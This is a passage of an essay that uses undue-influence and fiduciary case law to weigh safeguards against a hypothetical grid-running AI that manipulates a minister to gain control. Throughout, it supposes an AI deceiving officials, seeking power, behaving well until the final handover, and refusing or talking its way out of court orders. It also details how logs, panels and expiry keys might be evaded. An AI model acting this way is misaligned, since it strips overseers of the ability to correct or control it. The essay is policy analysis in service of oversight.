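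Records of the AI's conversations would be better evidence than most courts get. In the High Court of Justice's *De Wind v Wedge* (2008), a son had sold his mother's house under a power of attorney and received £54,818, which he said was a gift. By the trial, more than 15 years later, few documents survived and the main allegations depended on witnesses' memories. The judge in *Jennings* had more evidence, because the elderly woman whose niece had received her money used to write to her sister in America. Her letters helped him judge how she felt about her niece and the gifts, partly because the niece had not written them.

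A log of the AI's conversations would need similar protection. Humans would have to keep it on equipment the AI could not reach, in a form nobody could alter. Even then, it might omit what the AI told the minister's staff or the voters. Reviewers could also read every word without recognising the manipulation, especially if the AI knew they would be reading. A clean log is therefore modest evidence of free consent, while a gap is stronger evidence against the AI if the AI was responsible for keeping the log complete.

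The decision records that Lange wants developers to keep could show that a company had trained the AI to seek longer mandates, but would reveal less about aims the AI had acquired without anyone intending it.

### Who could advise the minister?

An adviser's approval is useful evidence only if the adviser is outside the AI's influence, has the facts and can understand the matter. Mrs Hart's solicitor lacked an important fact, as did the lawyer in *Inche Noriah*. Qld Estate Lawyers' *Carer/daughter’s undue influence house and bank transfers unwound* reports another case, in which the court did not treat advice as independent when the daughter who benefited was in the room.

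The solicitor in *Fry v Lane* (1888), reproduced in McKendrick's *Contract Law*, had two of these weaknesses. Two poor brothers sold their shares of a future inheritance for £170 and £270. An actuary valued the first brother's share at £475 when it was sold, and each share later produced £730. The solicitor acted for both the brothers and the buyer, a former client, and he had been qualified for only about 18 months. Justice Kay thought the solicitor had considered the buyer's interests too much to protect the brothers properly, and set the sales aside.

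The minister could choose among several kinds of adviser, but each has a weakness.

| Adviser | Outside the AI's influence? | Has the facts? | Can follow the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister's own staff | Unlikely, if they work with the AI every day | Mostly from the AI | In part |
| A retired engineer who has never used the AI | Probably | Only what people can collect without the AI | In part |
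| Another AI from the same developer | Doubtful, since it may share the first one's aims | Yes | Yes |
| An AI from a rival developer | Uncertain | Yes, if both companies allow it | Probably |
| An older, weaker AI | More likely, although the stronger AI might manipulate it | Yes | In part |

Human advisers will often have trouble following the matter, and AI advisers may not be independent. A rival company's AI looks like the best compromise, but it might have learned from much of the same data or have its own reasons to help another AI gain power.

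Consulting more AI systems helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five advisers has a 20% chance of approving a manipulated request. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five approve is 0.032%. But if there is also a 10% chance that they share a flaw that makes all of them approve, the chance that all the advisers approve is at least 10%, however many more the minister adds, so their agreement can cut the odds of manipulation by at most a factor of ten.

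Even an ideal adviser can fail to protect the minister, just as excellent advice did not stop Ms Thorne from signing. But if the adviser recommends the proposal, the minister's agreement looks much less suspicious.

### Could the AI ever prove it?

A country could arrange for better evidence by choosing a panel of engineers and ordinary citizens before the AI starts work and keeping its members away from the AI. The panel would have its own sensors on the grid and access to the protected log. The AI would have to make its case in specific claims that the panel could test. If it claimed that engineers cause blackouts by overruling it, for instance, the panel could examine each blackout, then compare a region where engineers stopped intervening for a year with one where they continued.

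The panel would then decide whether it would have granted the request. Suppose it approves 80% of the proposals that the minister accepted freely and 10% of those she accepted because the AI manipulated her. Its approval would cut the estimated chance of manipulation from 15% to about 2%. This evidence is valuable because a manipulative AI would find the panel's approval hard to arrange.

However, the panel mainly tests whether the proposal is good. An AI could manipulate the minister into accepting a plan that the panel would also like. That may not matter much if the plan is to buy better transformers, but it matters more if the plan changes who governs the grid. Some claims also cannot be tested. If an AI asks for control until 2060 and promises to give it back, nothing the panel can measure today would show whether it will.

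The panel would also become less useful over time. People who have never worked with the AI may not understand a grid that it has spent 20 years redesigning, and if they learned about the grid from the AI, they would no longer be independent.

An AI could probably justify proposals that are narrow, reversible and measurable. It probably couldn't justify a permanent transfer of control to the standard such a transfer deserves. The presumption would in practice ban these transfers, but only after an expensive hearing that the AI could not win without misleading the panel. A country that wants this result would do better to ban them openly.

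### Conflict rules and bans

Fiduciary law already has stricter rules than a presumption. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor did not accept the trustee's honesty as a defence and made him hold the lease for the child's benefit, even though the child could not have obtained it. He feared what would happen to other children's leases if trustees could profit when a landlord refused to renew.

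Lange applies the same reasoning to AI developers, because users cannot rely on conflicted judgment even when a particular decision turns out to be accurate. Correcting an assistant's answers does not remove the conflict if the developer still profits from engagement and controls the design. On this approach, an AI should not advise the minister on whether to give it a data centre, even if its advice would be good.

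A fiduciary can usually go ahead if the other person gives informed consent. In *Clark Boyce v Mouat* (1993), reported in The Independent's *Claim against solicitor lost* (1993), a solicitor acted for both a mother and her son when she mortgaged her house for the son's benefit. The solicitor told her to get independent advice and warned her that she would lose the house if her son did not pay. She signed anyway, her son went bankrupt, and she lost her case against the solicitors. The Privy Council held that no general rule forbids a solicitor from acting for both sides.

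With a superintelligent AI, this exception brings back the original problem, because the AI could manipulate the minister into consenting to the conflict. A country could remove the exception for the most dangerous transactions. For example, it could ban the AI from ever holding the only controls to a power station, regardless of what the minister agrees to or what the AI can prove.

Suppose the AI makes 100 requests to end human control of some part of the grid, and 20 of them involve manipulation. Under the presumption, reviewers approve 50 of the 80 honest requests and five of the manipulated ones. If each honest request is worth £10 million to the country, a ban on such requests would cost £500 million and prevent five abuses, so it would be worthwhile if the average abuse cost more than £100 million. If the AI could persuade the reviewers to approve everything, a ban would cost £800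 million and prevent 20 abuses, and the threshold would fall to £40 million. The case for a ban therefore gets stronger as the AI gets better at persuading reviewers.

A ban also works without anyone detecting manipulation, and the AI gets no hearing that it could win. But a ban has serious drawbacks. An honest AI could never earn more responsibility by behaving well, and people could not give it more even if they had excellent reasons. A ban can also hurt the people it protects. The 1763 ban did so by leaving Indigenous landowners with only one lawful buyer. An AI might also obtain what the ban forbids in a form that the drafters had not imagined.

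For these reasons, a ban makes sense only for a short list of decisions that would leave people unable to correct a mistake, such as scrapping the last manual controls. The presumption is better for everything else, including a longer mandate that leaves the controls in place.

### Undoing the decision

If the AI cannot rebut the presumption, the usual remedy would be rescission. If the minister rescinded a mandate after three years, the AI would give up control. Each side must return what it received (Bant, *Reconsidering the Role of Election in Rescission*, 2012), so the country might have to pay for the AI's useful work. *Rescission for undue influence* (O'Dell, 1998) lists four traditional limits on the remedy: affirmation, delay, third-party involvement, and the impossibility of restoring both sides to their original positions.

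#### Affirmation and delay

A person affirms a transaction by choosing to keep it when she could have undone it. According to Bant, someone with a common-law right to rescind for fraud or duress makes this choice once she is free of the fraud or duress. It remains unclear whether she must know that the law allows her to rescind, or only know the facts that give her that right.

If the minister still depends on the AI, her renewed approval in the third year is no better evidence than her approval in the first. Her delay in objecting should not count against her either. Miss Allcard lost because she waited to sue after leaving the sisterhood, but a country may never leave a superintelligent AI's influence. The US Supreme Court was more flexible about a six-year delay in *Allore v. Jewell* (1876), where a sick and isolated old woman had conveyed her land. The delay did not defeat the claim,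 because the recipient's use of the land had been worth as much as his improvements cost, and no evidence had been lost.

But if the time limit for challenging an agreement with the AI never starts, no such agreement is ever final. An honest AI could not rely on any bargain, and neither could a company that built a factory because the AI had promised it cheap electricity. A reasonable compromise would be to start the time limit once people outside the AI's influence, such as the panel, have seen the records and had a real opportunity to object. The protected log would also reduce the kind of harm to evidence that delay caused in *De Wind*.

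#### Third parties and changed circumstances

Rescission cannot usually take property from someone who bought it in good faith. Strangers had bought Mrs Hart's two houses, so the judge ordered Susan and her husband to pay money instead. Foskett says that they owed the market value of both houses, the £290,000, the tax on one of the sales and the executor's costs in the dispute, less £410,000 they had already paid. According to Law Journals' *Hart & anr v Burbidge & ors*, nobody accused the husband of exerting influence, but he had to pay because he shared the benefit and knew about the relationship. The Court of Appeal dismissed the couple's appeal, according to Counsel's *Hart and another v Burbidge and another*.

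Courts have also become more flexible when they cannot restore the original position exactly. In *O'Sullivan v Management Agency and Music Limited* (1985), the Court of Appeal accepted that a judge can set aside a transaction with a fiduciary if the result achieves practical justice. In *Cheese v Thomas*, for example, a man in his eighties paid £43,000 towards an £83,000 house in his great-nephew's name, where he expected to live for life. The great-nephew borrowed the other £40,000 but stopped paying the mortgage, and the house sold for about £55,000. Estates Gazette's *Cheese v Thomas* reports that the court made them share the loss in proportion to what they had paid, which on these figures would return about £28,500 to the older man.

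A judge can also keep the useful part of a bargain and reduce the price. In *The Medina* (1876), more than 500 pilgrims were stranded on a rock six feet above the sea, and the captain of another ship refused to take them off for less than £4,000. The court cut his reward to £1,800. If the minister gave the AI permanent control of the grid during a blackout, a court could let it finish restoring power for fair pay, but end its control when the emergency was over.

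#### Money instead of restoration

In *Mahoney v Purnell* (1996), Justice May combined rescission with equitable compensation, a money award, so that the claimant would not lose just because the original position could not be restored. O'Dell concludes that this difficulty should affect which remedy a court chooses, but should rarely leave a claimant without one. *Mahoney* gives claimants more than the traditional English view would allow, because on that view undue influence is not in itself a wrong for which a court can award damages.

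The amount depends partly on when the court values the property. Suppose the AI manipulated the minister into giving it a data centre worth £100 million and sold it two years later for £150 million, and that the data centre is worth £400 million by judgment. Bant finds that when the recipient has sold the property, courts most often use the sale price and hardly ever the value at judgment. An AI that could multiply money quickly might therefore profit from the manipulation even after paying the full award.

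The larger problem is that money may not buy back what the country has lost. If the manual controls are gone and the engineers who used them have retired, the country might spend ten years rebuilding the controls and training new engineers, and it would depend on the AI in the meantime.

### Who would enforce it?

Mrs Osborn had to return Mr Pritler's money because a court had officers who could seize her property if she refused. A court could probably enforce an order against a company that runs an AI in much the same way, as long as the company still controlled the AI. The court could fine the company, take its assets or order it to switch the AI off.

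An order against the AI itself would do little unless somebody could make it comply. The judge would be telling the system that supplies the country's electricity to give up control, while the police and engineers needed that electricity to do their jobs. An honest AI would obey, but a manipulative one might refuse or persuade officials that obeying would be too dangerous. The remedy would therefore be least reliable after the most damaging decisions.

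It would be safer to keep the AI from acquiring irreversible power until someone has checked the decision. The Etridge protocol similarly requires the bank to wait for the solicitor's confirmation. A country could apply this idea in three ways.

| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed effect | The decision does nothing until a review ends | Nobody has to take power back from the AI | The AI can keep persuading people during the review |
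| Staged transfer | The AI takes over one district at a time | People see how it behaves while they still control the rest | The AI may behave well until the last stage |
| Fixed expiry | The AI's authority ends on a set date unless people renew it | Doing nothing ends the arrangement | An expired AI may refuse to hand over control |

Delayed effect is the best of these for irreversible decisions, because it does not depend on the AI's cooperation. If the minister agrees to scrap the manual controls, they can stay in place for a year while the panel examines her reasons. The review must end in refusal if the panel misses its deadline, because otherwise the AI could win by overwhelming the panel with documents.

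A staged transfer is more useful when people need to learn how well the AI performs. Suppose the country has 20 districts and hands one to the AI every six months. If the AI abuses its power in the third, engineers still run the other 17. But a patient AI could wait until it had all 20, and its good behaviour in the first 19 would be poor evidence of what it would do then. The country could reduce this danger by never handing over the last few districts, which would also give engineers somewhere to practise.

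An expiry date in a contract gives little protection if the AI can ignore it. The date is more effective if the AI physically needs something that humans supply, such as a digital key that a separate office issues each month and that the AI cannot forge or bypass. If the office issued no key, control would return to the engineers. They would have to be ready to take over, because even an honest mistake in the office could otherwise cause a blackout. An official influenced by the AI might keep issuing keys for 30 years, so the people who decide whether to renew should have had as little contact with the AI as possible.
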